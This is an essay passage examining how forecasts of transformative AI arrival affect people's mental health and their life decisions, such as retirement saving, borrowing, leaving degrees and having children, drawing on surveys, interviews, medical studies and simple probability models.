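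A government can avoid some of these bets by tying a rule to what AI can do instead of to a year. For example, it could pass a law now that requires outside testing once a company's AI can carry out most of the company's research. The tests would start when they were needed, whether that was in 2027 or 2040, and politicians could support the law without believing anyone's forecast. This approach works less well for security against foreign spies, because the security may take years to build and has to be ready before the AI worth stealing exists. To decide when to start building it, a government has to judge how likely an early arrival is, so ministers need experts to give them a more exact answer than "soon".

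## What timelines do to mental health

Yudkowsky thinks timelines are bad for mental health, and other people who work on AI risk say the subject has made them miserable. But if a woman lies awake after reading "50% by 2030", the cause could be the number itself, her belief that a catastrophe is coming, a habit of checking whether the forecast has moved, or friends who talk about little else. She would have been better off not hearing the number if it is the cause, but hiding it won't help much if the cause is her belief, because she will still expect the catastrophe and will have to guess when it will happen.

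### What forecasters and researchers say about themselves

In the summer of 2025, a few months after *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo wrote that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to have timelines that were lengthening again, as they had not between 2020 and 2024. He was commenting on Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), an essay about fear among people who worry about AI. In the same discussion he put an even chance on arrival by the end of 2028, three and a half years away. Few people would find that date comforting, so his relief probably came from the date moving later. If so, the return to earlier dates in 2026 may have undone that relief.

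Another participant said he had sometimes been depressed, but that this had little to do with timelines and more to do with where he was working or his own psychological mistakes. He thought he would work about as hard if he expected transformative AI five years earlier or fifteen years later.

A third thought AGI before 2030 was quite plausible but felt relaxed most of the time. This person became stressed when an AI company announced something striking or a new paper claimed a breakthrough, and they had to find out whether their optimism had been a mistake. A fourth needed about a decade to get over the despair of learning about such risks and the guilt of not living up to demanding moral standards. This person was now happier and more productive, and was still working on the problem.

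These are a few people who chose to comment, and those in the worst state may not have. But they show that people can expect AGI soon without being unhappy most of the time. Changes in the outlook seem to have affected at least two of them more than the outlook itself.

Having no number can be distressing too. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, a psychotherapist who treats people in the field describes several clients, with details changed to protect them. One, called Bella, is anxious partly because she can't work out whether she has one year left or five, and her own therapist makes her feel worse by treating the fear as irrational. A forecast might help Bella by replacing "any moment now" with something more definite, but she might also start checking it every morning. The psychotherapist describes her as an anxious person who recently became interested in AI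 safety, so some of her anxiety probably predates that interest.

### Jessica Taylor's account

The most detailed account of a breakdown in which timelines played some part comes from Jessica Taylor, who had called short timelines a scam in 2019. She worked from 2015 to 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded to study how to make advanced AI safe. She also spent time around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clearer thinking.

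In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Taylor recalls that early in 2017 a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AGI would arrive within 5 to 15 years. MIRI's leaders also came to expect it sooner. She says that MIRI then became very secretive and told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. When she doubted that AGI was so close, people tried hard to change her mind. Someone also discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, arguing that discussing it openly would make AI come sooner.

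In October 2017 she had a psychotic episode in which she believed she was evil and had destroyed significant parts of the world. She says it involved psychedelic drugs, which she had taken to try to fix several deep psychological problems at once. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and was severely depressed afterward. For more than a year, people had encouraged her to take seriously the possibility that a blog post about AI forecasting could help destroy the world. She asks whether it is surprising that she came to believe she could destroy everything by thinking.

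Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that Taylor had left out the main cause. He blamed a social circle of MIRI's critics, which he thought had encouraged people to distrust MIRI and take drugs, though he acknowledged that he lacked hard evidence for some points. Taylor rejected this in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). She wrote that she had taken psychedelics before she knew that circle well, and that its influence was a minor factor. She gave more weight to MIRI's secrecy and to her job, which included thinking seriously about scenarios in which AI tortures enormous numbers of people.

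A former colleague who had been at MIRI for almost the same period agreed that its leaders had moved sharply towards earlier dates and had tried to persuade others. The colleague thought the leaders were sincere, and didn't remember any rule against knowing roughly what other people were doing. Scrupulosity, an excessive fear of doing wrong, seemed to the colleague to be a common factor in several people's breakdowns.

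Outsiders can't settle which of these causes mattered most. Even basic facts got distorted as people retold them. In *The speed of rumor*, a participant describes having to correct someone who had misstated a damaging detail about another person.

By Taylor's own account, though, the expected date did less harm than the secrecy and the sense of enormous personal responsibility. She didn't agree with her colleagues' date herself. She also complains that she couldn't publish a forecast, which weakens the case for discouraging talk of timelines to protect people. If colleagues treat a date as too dangerous to discuss, people may become more afraid of it, and those who doubt it have nobody to check their doubts with.

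### Did the distress come first?

Valentine, who helped found CFAR, suspects that much of the distress was there before the forecasts. His parents had lived through warnings that the air would become unbreathable by the 1970s, computers would fail in 2000 and the world would end in 2012. His father thought people who couldn't face their own deaths were projecting the fear onto the world. Valentine isn't sure the fear is always of death, but he thinks something similar may be happening with AI.

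Valentine gives one example of how this could work. Some people may carry pain from infancy, before they had words for it, that makes the whole world seem frightening. When they tell one another how doomed everyone is, the agreement feels a little like being heard. But nobody has comforted them, so they need a more frightening story next time. A friend of his compared the result to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. Valentine doesn't insist on the details, and he accepts that the danger from AI is real.

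If he is right, people in distress seek out forecasts of doom, and hiding the forecasts would barely help them because they would find something else to dread. This selection could make timelines look harmful even if they aren't. Suppose that 15% of people are prone to anxiety, and that they are three times as likely as everyone else to enter the field of AI risk. About 35% of the people in the field would then be prone to anxiety, even if nothing they read there had hurt them.

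Valentine proposed that people reconsider their focus on doom in January 2028 if the situation still feels much as it did in mid-2025. One commenter objected that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so they would learn very little from a quiet 2028. Valentine replied that he was instead asking what people should expect to see if distress was driving the talk of doom. Forecasts that kept proving too early would be one sign, but he admitted that this test would be slow and noisy.

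One commenter argued that timelines matter much more to people's emotions than to their strategy, so a community that talks about them far more than its strategy requires is probably responding to emotion. But people also talk about dates because they are easy to remember and compare, and because newspapers like to report them. Even strong evidence of emotion wouldn't show that infant trauma caused it. Another commenter thought apocalyptic beliefs appeal to people who want an excuse not to deal with unpaid bills and dirty dishes, and that motive would produce much the same excess of gloomy talk.

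A better test would measure people's anxiety before they heard about AI risk and then follow them for several years. The results would support Valentine if those who later took up the subject had started out more anxious than everyone else, and count against him if they had started out no different and got worse. He concedes that his idea is hard to refute conclusively, and that someone quite sure of their view of AI could reasonably ignore it as a distraction.

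His hypothesis also isn't evidence about when AGI will arrive. An anxious person may be early to notice a real danger that a calm person misses. Someone who suspects that fear is shaping her forecast can return to evidence that doesn't depend on her mood, such as METR's measurements, and ask a more cheerful friend what date he would infer from it.

### What surveys have measured

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Spencer Greenberg, an entrepreneur who runs psychological studies, described a survey of people working on AI safety. The median respondent reported six psychological problems. The most common was difficulty switching off from work, at 68%, followed by imposter syndrome at 60% and burnout at 59%. Guilt affected 56%, and anxiety or worry 54%. Only 29% reported hopelessness or depression, and 22% fear of death. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder.

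Fear of death would probably rank higher on the list if the belief that everyone will soon die were causing most of the distress. The most common problems are familiar from other competitive jobs. In 2021 Emily Satinsky and colleagues combined 16 studies of PhD students and found that about 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression, though their measure was stricter than asking people to tick problems on a list. Like PhD students, many people in AI safety move between short fellowships and grants without knowing where they will work next. But respondents who can't switch off may feel that way because they think little time is left, and the percentages don't distinguish this from ordinary overwork. It would help to know whether respondents who expect AGI in 2028 feel worse than colleagues who expect it in 2045.

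Studies of the general public have their own problems. In a 2024 questionnaire study of existential anxiety about AI, Joud Alkhalifah and colleagues reported fear of death in 96% of 300 people in Saudi Arabia and anxiety about meaninglessness in 93%. It is hard to believe that the public is more than four times as likely to fear death from AI as people who study the danger for a living. The two surveys asked different questions, and people can agree with a researcher's statement about fear without being troubled by that fear.

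### What therapists heard in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI developers were gambling with people's lives. CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports that Jenny and Justin Matthews, a married couple who both treat anxiety, had seen more clients who were anxious about AI. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, citing the New York Times, reports that Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, said she had never seen an existential threat like this in her career. About half the therapists at a workshop in Oregon said that clients raised existential worries about AI, according to *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي* in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

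The resignation can't explain all of this. Mediafax's *Munca în era AI*, a Romanian report from January, already described therapists hearing more about AI, and one said he most often heard a fear of becoming useless. Justin Matthews also thought uncertainty about jobs explained much of his clients' anxiety. The Argentine news site Infobae, relaying the Washington Post, reports that most distress about AI concerns more immediate matters than a superintelligence taking over, and that job loss is the most widespread concern. Other clients worried about privacy, fraud, fake videos and a general loss of control.

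Hardly any of these worries are about when transformative AI will arrive. Even Coxon, in Infobae's account, warned of a more than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone but didn't give a year. Someone afraid of losing her job might well want to know when it could happen, but that depends more on her employer's plans than on when transformative AI arrives.

Asharq Al-Awsat reports that one patient, a mother of three with obsessive-compulsive disorder, thought about AI almost continuously for days after reading the latest doomsday predictions and learning that people were using AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. She came to believe that she would somehow be safe if she kept thinking about the danger. Her therapist helped by reminding her that some things were outside her control. For someone like her, a new forecast could easily set off another few days of the same thoughts,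 but so could plenty of other news.

These reports can't show how common such distress is, because therapists see people who seek help and journalists look for therapists who have noticed a trend. The polls cover the general public but measure milder feelings. In a 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Boston 25 News' *Survey* reports that roughly one in four Americans named AI as a source of anxiety, but that figure comes from Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy.

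### Learning your risk of Huntington's disease

No known trial has given people different arrival dates for transformative AI and then followed their mental health. The closest is Menon and Zhang's experiment, in which naming an earlier year for job losses generally didn't make readers more worried. But it measured opinions right after people read one short text. Doctors have studied the effects of frightening predictions for much longer.

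Huntington's disease destroys parts of the brain, usually from middle age, and has no cure. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. In 1992 Sandi Wiggins and colleagues reported on 135 people at risk who had joined a Canadian testing programme. Tests at the time could greatly change a person's estimated risk but couldn't make it certain. The estimate rose for 37 people and fell for 58. The other 40 learned nothing new, because their test was uninformative or they chose not to be tested. The researchers measured distress, depression and well-being before the test and three times over the following year.

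People whose risk had gone down felt less distressed. People whose risk had gone up were on average no worse than before, and their distress and depression declined slightly over the year. After twelve months, both groups were less depressed and had greater well-being than the people who had learned nothing new.

That gives some support to the view that a stated probability is kinder than vague dread, but an average over 37 people can hide someone who did very badly. In 1999 Elisabeth Almqvist and colleagues collected reports on 4,527 people around the world who had taken such tests. Of these, 44 people, about 1%, had killed themselves, attempted suicide or been admitted to a psychiatric hospital. Many of the 44 already had symptoms of the disease. Among those without symptoms, 13 had one of these outcomes within a year of the test, and 11 of the 13 had received bad news.

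The comparison with AI is weak in several places. Everyone in the Canadian programme had volunteered and received counselling, whereas people often come across AI forecasts without wanting to. A Huntington's test measures something in the patient's own body and its result rarely changes, while an AI forecast is a judgement that another forecaster may contradict the same day. If much of the benefit came from ending the uncertainty, few people will get it from "30% by 2030". The test also showed only whether the disease was likely, not when it would start, which is what a timeline estimates.

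### Being told how long is left

Doctors sometimes tell cancer patients how long they are likely to live. In 2015 Andrea Enzinger and colleagues published a study of 590 people with advanced cancer, half of whom died within about five and a half months. Although 71% wanted to know their life expectancy, only 18% remembered a doctor telling them. Among patients willing to estimate how long they would live, the median estimate was 12 months for those who remembered being told and 48 months for the others. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that patients who remembered being told were no sadder or more anxious than the others, and got on no worse with their doctors.

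The doctors may have been franker with patients who seemed able to bear it. In 2014 Areej El-Jawahri and colleagues found the opposite pattern among 50 patients with advanced cancer. Those who recognised that they were terminally ill were more anxious and had a lower quality of life, though they may also have been sicker. In 2013 Liesbeth van Vliet and colleagues avoided such differences between patients by randomly assigning about a hundred women to watch different versions of a filmed consultation and imagine themselves as the patient. Explicit information about survival left the women less uncertain and no more anxious, but they were only imagining the illness.

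A doctor can base a prognosis on thousands of similar patients, but an AI forecaster has no past cases to draw on, so a person could spend years grieving over a date that turns out to be wrong by decades. An honest prognosis was usually bad news for the patients because their own guesses were far too hopeful, whereas an honest AI forecast may be good news. A reader who took the title *AI 2027* as a firm prediction might have been relieved to learn that its lead author, when it came out, thought AGI would probably arrive after 2027.

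Some patients didn't want to know, and that part of the comparison applies well to AI timelines. People can ask a friend who is frightened of AI whether she wants to hear a date before offering one.

### Snakes under rocks

Archy de Berker and colleagues (2016) studied how uncertainty affects stress. Their 45 volunteers played a computer game in which they guessed whether a snake was hiding under a rock. Whenever there was a snake, they received a painful electric shock to the hand. The odds kept changing, so the players had to keep learning. The researchers measured the players' sweating, pupil size and self-reported stress. Stress was highest when the chance of a shock was 50%, higher even than when a shock was certain.

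Someone who dwells on whether transformative AI will arrive before or after a forecaster's median year is thinking about a 50% chance, the odds that were most stressful in the game. But if the forecast is a constant 10% chance per year, the chance in any given week is only about 0.2%, so the same person can be almost certain that it won't arrive this week. Both figures come from the same forecast, so a frightened reader may do better to think about the week.

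We can't tell from the game whether this would work. The players found out within seconds whether they had been right, and the pain soon passed, while a person worrying about AI may wait decades. Few people would feel calmer if their chance of dying from AI rose from 50% to 99%. Stating a probability also leaves most of the uncertainty in place, because someone who says "50% by 2033" still doesn't know whether transformative AI will arrive by then. The stress also had some use in the game, since players whose stress followed the uncertainty more closely were better at guessing where the snakes were.

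### How often to look

Kokotajlo's relief at lengthening timelines and the other commenter's stress at each announcement suggest that frequent updates cause distress of their own. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a reader's expected date is as likely to move later as earlier each time she checks, and that a move earlier hurts her twice as much as an equal move later pleases her. Psychologists have found roughly this ratio when people lose and win money. If she checks more often, she sees the year's movement in smaller steps, but there are many more of them and half are unpleasant, so her net distress over the year grows.

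Under these assumptions, her net distress grows with the square root of the number of times she looks. A weekly reader would suffer about 3.6 times as much as a quarterly one (√(52/4)), though both would know the same forecast date at the end of the year. Real forecasts don't move so neatly, and some people enjoy following them.

Evidence from other frightening news is similar. Alison Holman, Dana Rose Garfin and Roxane Cohen Silver surveyed 4,675 American adults after the bombing of the Boston Marathon in 2013. People who had followed the coverage for at least six hours a day in the week afterwards reported more acute stress than people with direct experience of the attack. The cause is again unclear, because the coverage may have upset them, or people who were already upset may have been unable to stop watching.

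The therapists who spoke to CBS News recommended limiting how much people read about AI, and Justin Matthews distinguished reading out of interest from reading to quiet a fear. Someone who opens a new forecast hoping it will calm her down will probably need another one soon. She could instead decide to look only four times a year, which is fairly easy because the AI Futures Project plans to publish quarterly. She could also ask a friend to tell her about anything in between that she would have to act on.

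Forecasters could also help anxious readers, but it isn't obvious how. After *AI 2027* appeared, a reader who worked in climate science proposed that outside experts, including sceptics of short timelines, should vouch for such scenarios before publication, partly because the scenarios can harm people's mental health. One of its authors was sympathetic but thought a sceptic's approval might make things worse, since frightened readers would find the scenario harder to dismiss. He hoped the second ending, in which people slow AI development and survive, had helped. That ending may well help an anxious reader more than a later date would, because it gives her some idea of what people could do.

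## What planning by a date costs in life and work

People can change their lives because of a timeline without being distressed by it. In *No-one in my org puts money in their pension*, Tobes (2024) recalls talking to an alignment researcher at a party in London in the summer of 2022. The researcher cheerfully described his plan for controlling superintelligence and mentioned that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. Tobes says he spent the next few weeks wondering whether to cut his own contributions, and was still undecided a year later.

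The story is second-hand, and Tobes warns that his memory is only so-so. He doesn't name the employer or say how many people worked there. Most evidence about what people give up because of a timeline is of this kind.

### Who has stopped saving

Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026) reports that Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, still has the retirement account he opened at Google but stopped paying into it about ten years ago. He thinks humanity probably has less than a decade left. In November, Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarised Business Insider's interviews with Soares and five other AI safety experts. Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* covers the same interviews in Swedish and adds some details.

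| Expert | Stated risk of extinction or catastrophe from AI | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% within a century, unless humanity changes course | Saves as much as he can |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% in his lifetime | Still plans for retirement |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% within ten years | Stopped about ten years ago |
| David Krueger | Over 50%, perhaps within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
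| Adam Gleave | 15% over several decades | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch | Thinks extinction possible | Has changed nothing |

The forecasts in the first and third rows would be the same if the risk were constant, though neither man said it was. If humanity had a 50% chance of surviving each decade, its chance of surviving a century would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so "50% within ten years" would imply "99.9% within a century". Both men would then have a one in eight chance of needing money in thirty years. Yampolskiy says he saves because he would rather not be poor in the 0.1% of cases where humanity survives. His case for saving is stronger than that, because he will need the money if humanity survives until his old age, even if it doesn't survive the century.

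Six people chosen by a journalist can't show how common any of this is. Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* reports that about 200 readers of a Business Insider newsletter answered a question about Elon Musk's prediction that AI will make everyone rich. Of those, 6%, or roughly a dozen people, were happy to let AI take care of their retirement. That doesn't show how many people have stopped saving because they expect to die.

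### Thirty years at 10%

Suppose a woman plans to retire in thirty years and thinks transformative AI has a constant 10% annual chance of arriving. The chance that it still hasn't arrived when she retires is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If she allows that her whole way of thinking about AI may be wrong, and so thinks the annual chance is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, the chance rises to about 39%.

Even a little of this doubt greatly raises her chance of retiring before transformative AI arrives. If she is 80% sure of the higher figure, that chance is 18%, more than four times what it would be if she were certain, though her median year is only about two years later. She might tell a friend "2034 or so" in either case, but that answer leaves out the chance her pension depends on. Planning by 2034 would ignore that chance too, even if she never told anyone the date.

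A participant in *How much money should we be saving for retirement* suggests estimating the chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by retirement and saving that fraction of the usual amount. The participant thinks the right amount is somewhat higher than this. It could be much higher, because the rule ignores how bad it is to be old and poor. The last column below assumes that an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone with half as much to live on, which is within the range economists commonly use.

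| Her belief about the annual chance | No arrival in 30 years | Saving under the rule | Saving if she fears poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 100% | 15% of income | 15% of income |
| Certain it is 10% | 4% | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| 80% sure it is 10%, otherwise 1% | 18% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Equally likely to be 10% or 1% | 39% | 5.9% | 11.4% |

These figures leave out any state pension, which would lower the last column. They also assume that savings are worthless once transformative AI arrives, which may well be wrong. Savings would be useless if everyone died, and unnecessary if AI made everyone rich and governments shared the wealth, but people without savings could be in serious trouble if AI took most jobs and governments shared little. Gleave saves more for roughly this reason, and has put part of his money into companies that should profit from AI. The Straits Times' *AI may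 be useful, but you still need to save for retirement* points out that if AI cured cancer, people would live longer and need more money. If the woman who is certain of 10% thinks there is a one in five chance that she will need her savings as much after transformative AI arrives as she would if it didn't, her chance of needing them rises from 4% to 23%, even though her forecast of the date hasn't changed.

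Many people in AI safety expect AGI soon but also expect humanity to survive it. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leading people in the field, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 and a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100.

Saving also costs less if people can get the money back. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz advises people to keep building up assets and notes that Americans can empty a retirement account early for a 10% penalty plus tax. If an employer adds $50 to each $100 a saver pays in, she still has $135 before tax after withdrawing it all. Refusing the employer's money is therefore a mistake even for someone who expects the world to end in five years, provided she stays in the job long enough to keep it. A British saver usually can't touch a pension before 55, so the researcher at the party had a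 better reason than an American would for paying in the minimum.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, similarly told Marketplace for *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) that he was keeping money out of his retirement account so that he could reach it in a disaster. Two years later, Tangermann reported in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, citing The Atlantic, that Hendrycks didn't expect humanity to be around when he retired.

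Others change their minds much faster. When Tobes posted his essay on another forum as tobyj, one reader replied that the past week's AI news, mainly Google's Gemini 1.5, had made them regret putting any money into their pension. A plan for the next several decades shouldn't depend on one product launch. If it does, the saver probably gave too little weight to the chance that transformative AI arrives late.

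### Loans that fall due

Zvi advises against borrowing as much as possible, except for a mortgage, in the expectation that the world will end before the debt is due. He asks what borrowers intend to do if the loan falls due in 2033 and the world hasn't ended. If transformative AI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, there is a 35% chance that it won't have arrived when a ten-year loan comes due. For someone who thinks annual chances of 10% and 1% are equally likely, that figure is 63%. Most lenders also require monthly payments, which start long before the ten years are up.

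Investors who bet on disaster have the same problem. According to *You can't really bet on doom*, many such bets lose money long before they pay off, if they ever do, so an investor who is right about the disaster can still go broke before it happens.

A borrower knows when her loan is due, so a forecast in probabilities helps her estimate how likely she is to have to repay it. If she knows only her median year for the arrival of transformative AI, she may assume she won't have to repay any loan due after that year.

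### Degrees and children

Joshua Clymer took a gap year from Columbia University in the autumn of 2022 to work on AI safety. By the following May, Marketplace reported, he didn't expect to go back. He thought AI would very probably replace most jobs within two decades, and he wanted to help prevent a catastrophe while there was still work for him to do. A colleague had left Stanford for similar reasons. 24sata's *Strah od 'superinteligentne' AI tjera studente Harvarda i MIT-a da napuste faks*, a Croatian summary of a Forbes report, describes students leaving Harvard and MIT because they fear advanced AI or think the job market is changing faster than their courses, but gives no figure for how many have left.

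Suppose a student cares only about earnings, has two years of study left and could work for forty years if she left now. If AI doesn't interrupt her career, the degree has to raise her pay by about 5% to make up for two years without wages. If there is a constant 10% annual chance that AI ends her career, the required raise is about 24%, because she expects far fewer years of work. If she thinks annual chances of 10% and 1% are equally likely, the required raise is about 10%. American graduates earn roughly 50% more than people who left college without a degree, although part of that gap reflects who finishes. Ignoring fees, a 10% annual chance that AI ends her career is therefore probably not enough reason to leave.

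Clymer wanted to do safety work early, as people do when they choose projects by their timelines, so this calculation doesn't settle whether his decision was right. He also started with a gap year, which let him try the work before giving up his degree. Students who leave because they expect no programming jobs are acting on a belief about the job market, and might leave even if they thought transformative AI was fifty years away.

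People can't put off having children indefinitely. Krueger has decided not to have any. A commenter on Zvi's essay made the same choice because they didn't want their children to die early. Zvi thinks children are worth having even if the world then ends, and says he would much rather exist for a while than never exist. They could disagree about whether a short life is worth starting even if they all agreed on the forecast.

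The date alone can make the risk look worse than it is. If transformative AI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, there is an 85% chance that it arrives before a child born today turns 18. But if its arrival had a one in four chance of killing everyone, the child's chance of dying that way before 18 would be about 21%. For parents who think annual chances of 10% and 1% are equally likely, it would be about 13%. Those are still terrible odds, but nearly one in five American children died before the age of five in 1900, and people went on having families, though they had much less choice. A couple in their late thirties who wait to see whether 2030 passes quietly may by then be unable to have children.

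Parents also have to decide what future to prepare their children for. The economist Anton Korinek and his wife Sharon told Marketplace that they weren't saving for college because they didn't expect their children to go, and that they were taking an extra, very expensive holiday. If they are wrong, their children may have to pay for college themselves. Julia Wise, in *Raising children on the eve of AI*, worries about becoming a crackpot who leaves her children unprepared for a fairly normal life. The blogger jefftk argues in *Personal AI Planning* that if AI makes everyone rich or dead, his choices as a parent will hardly matter, so he prepares his children for a world where AI turns out to be no bigger than the internet. His reasoning is sensible for those two extremes but neglects outcomes in between, such as a world where people survive but can't find work.

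### Working without rest

Someone who expects transformative AI in two years may work at a pace they can't sustain for longer. Zvi thinks they will probably exhaust themselves before it arrives. Even the most extreme forecasts he had seen by 2023, which made doom likely within a decade, left plenty of time for people to wear themselves out. He also thinks people should stay healthy and solvent in case they get a chance to make a difference later.

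Suppose a researcher who works steadily produces 1 unit a year. If she sprints, she produces 1.3 units a year for eighteen months, then burns out and produces nothing for a year before sprinting again. Sprinting puts her ahead for about 23 months, but then she falls behind where steady work would have put her and never catches up. If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, she can expect to produce about 7.8 units before it arrives by repeating this cycle, and 9.5 by working steadily. Sprinting is better only if the annual chance is above about 46%.

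The inputs are invented, and someone who tolerates long hours well should sprint at lower odds. Burnout also may not depend mainly on hours. One commenter on Valentine's essay argued that people burn out when their effort stops producing rewards they can feel. If so, a researcher who sees no progress might burn out on a forty-hour week.

Another commenter there proposed that most people relax more now and work harder as the end gets near, while a few keep working at full effort in case it comes early. The commenter exempted anyone who already thought the end was less than two years away. But if the chance of the end coming is the same each year, the median date moves back with every year that passes, so a person who waits for it to get close before working harder will never start. She would do better to start when AI reaches a chosen capability, just as a government can write a law that takes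 effect at that point.

By November 2026 some people thought they had seen enough evidence to act. Anyone who shares Lifland's worry about losing control of AI within 3 to 12 months, and thinks it likely, has a good case for working flat out now, but should also decide when to stop. Another participant in the same discussion suggested that people who expect the world to end in 2027 should commit to taking it easy in 2028. Without such a limit, a person could work flat out until 2027, then 2028, then 2029, and be exhausted by the time her work mattered most. Naming a year does some harm here because it makes the effort look as if it will end then.

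### Carrying on as usual

A person who refuses to think about dates still makes choices that depend on them. If she saves 15% of her income, starts a long degree and puts off travel until she retires, she is acting as though transformative AI will come late or change little. Suppose she earns $60,000, the chance of arrival is really 10% a year, and her savings will be worthless when it arrives. By the savings table above, she should save about $3,500 a year, but she is saving $9,000. By the median arrival year, she will have saved about $36,000 that she would have been better off spending.

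*You will be OK* argues for living mostly as though you will survive, because fatalism leads to bad decisions. This is reasonable advice for someone about to give up her pension, but less useful to someone who has never considered that her plans might need to change.

Tobes remembers colleagues in January 2020 dismissing the new virus in China as media hype. A few weeks later, he and his housemates rolled their eyes at another housemate who was carrying crates of canned food up to his room. The food cost little, and he could eat it whether or not a pandemic came. Few changes people make because of AI are as easy to reverse, but some come close. One respondent to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* was still saving for retirement, but spent more freely, threw more parties for loved ones and had moved into AI work. They could live like that for forty years without much regret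 if transformative AI took that long.
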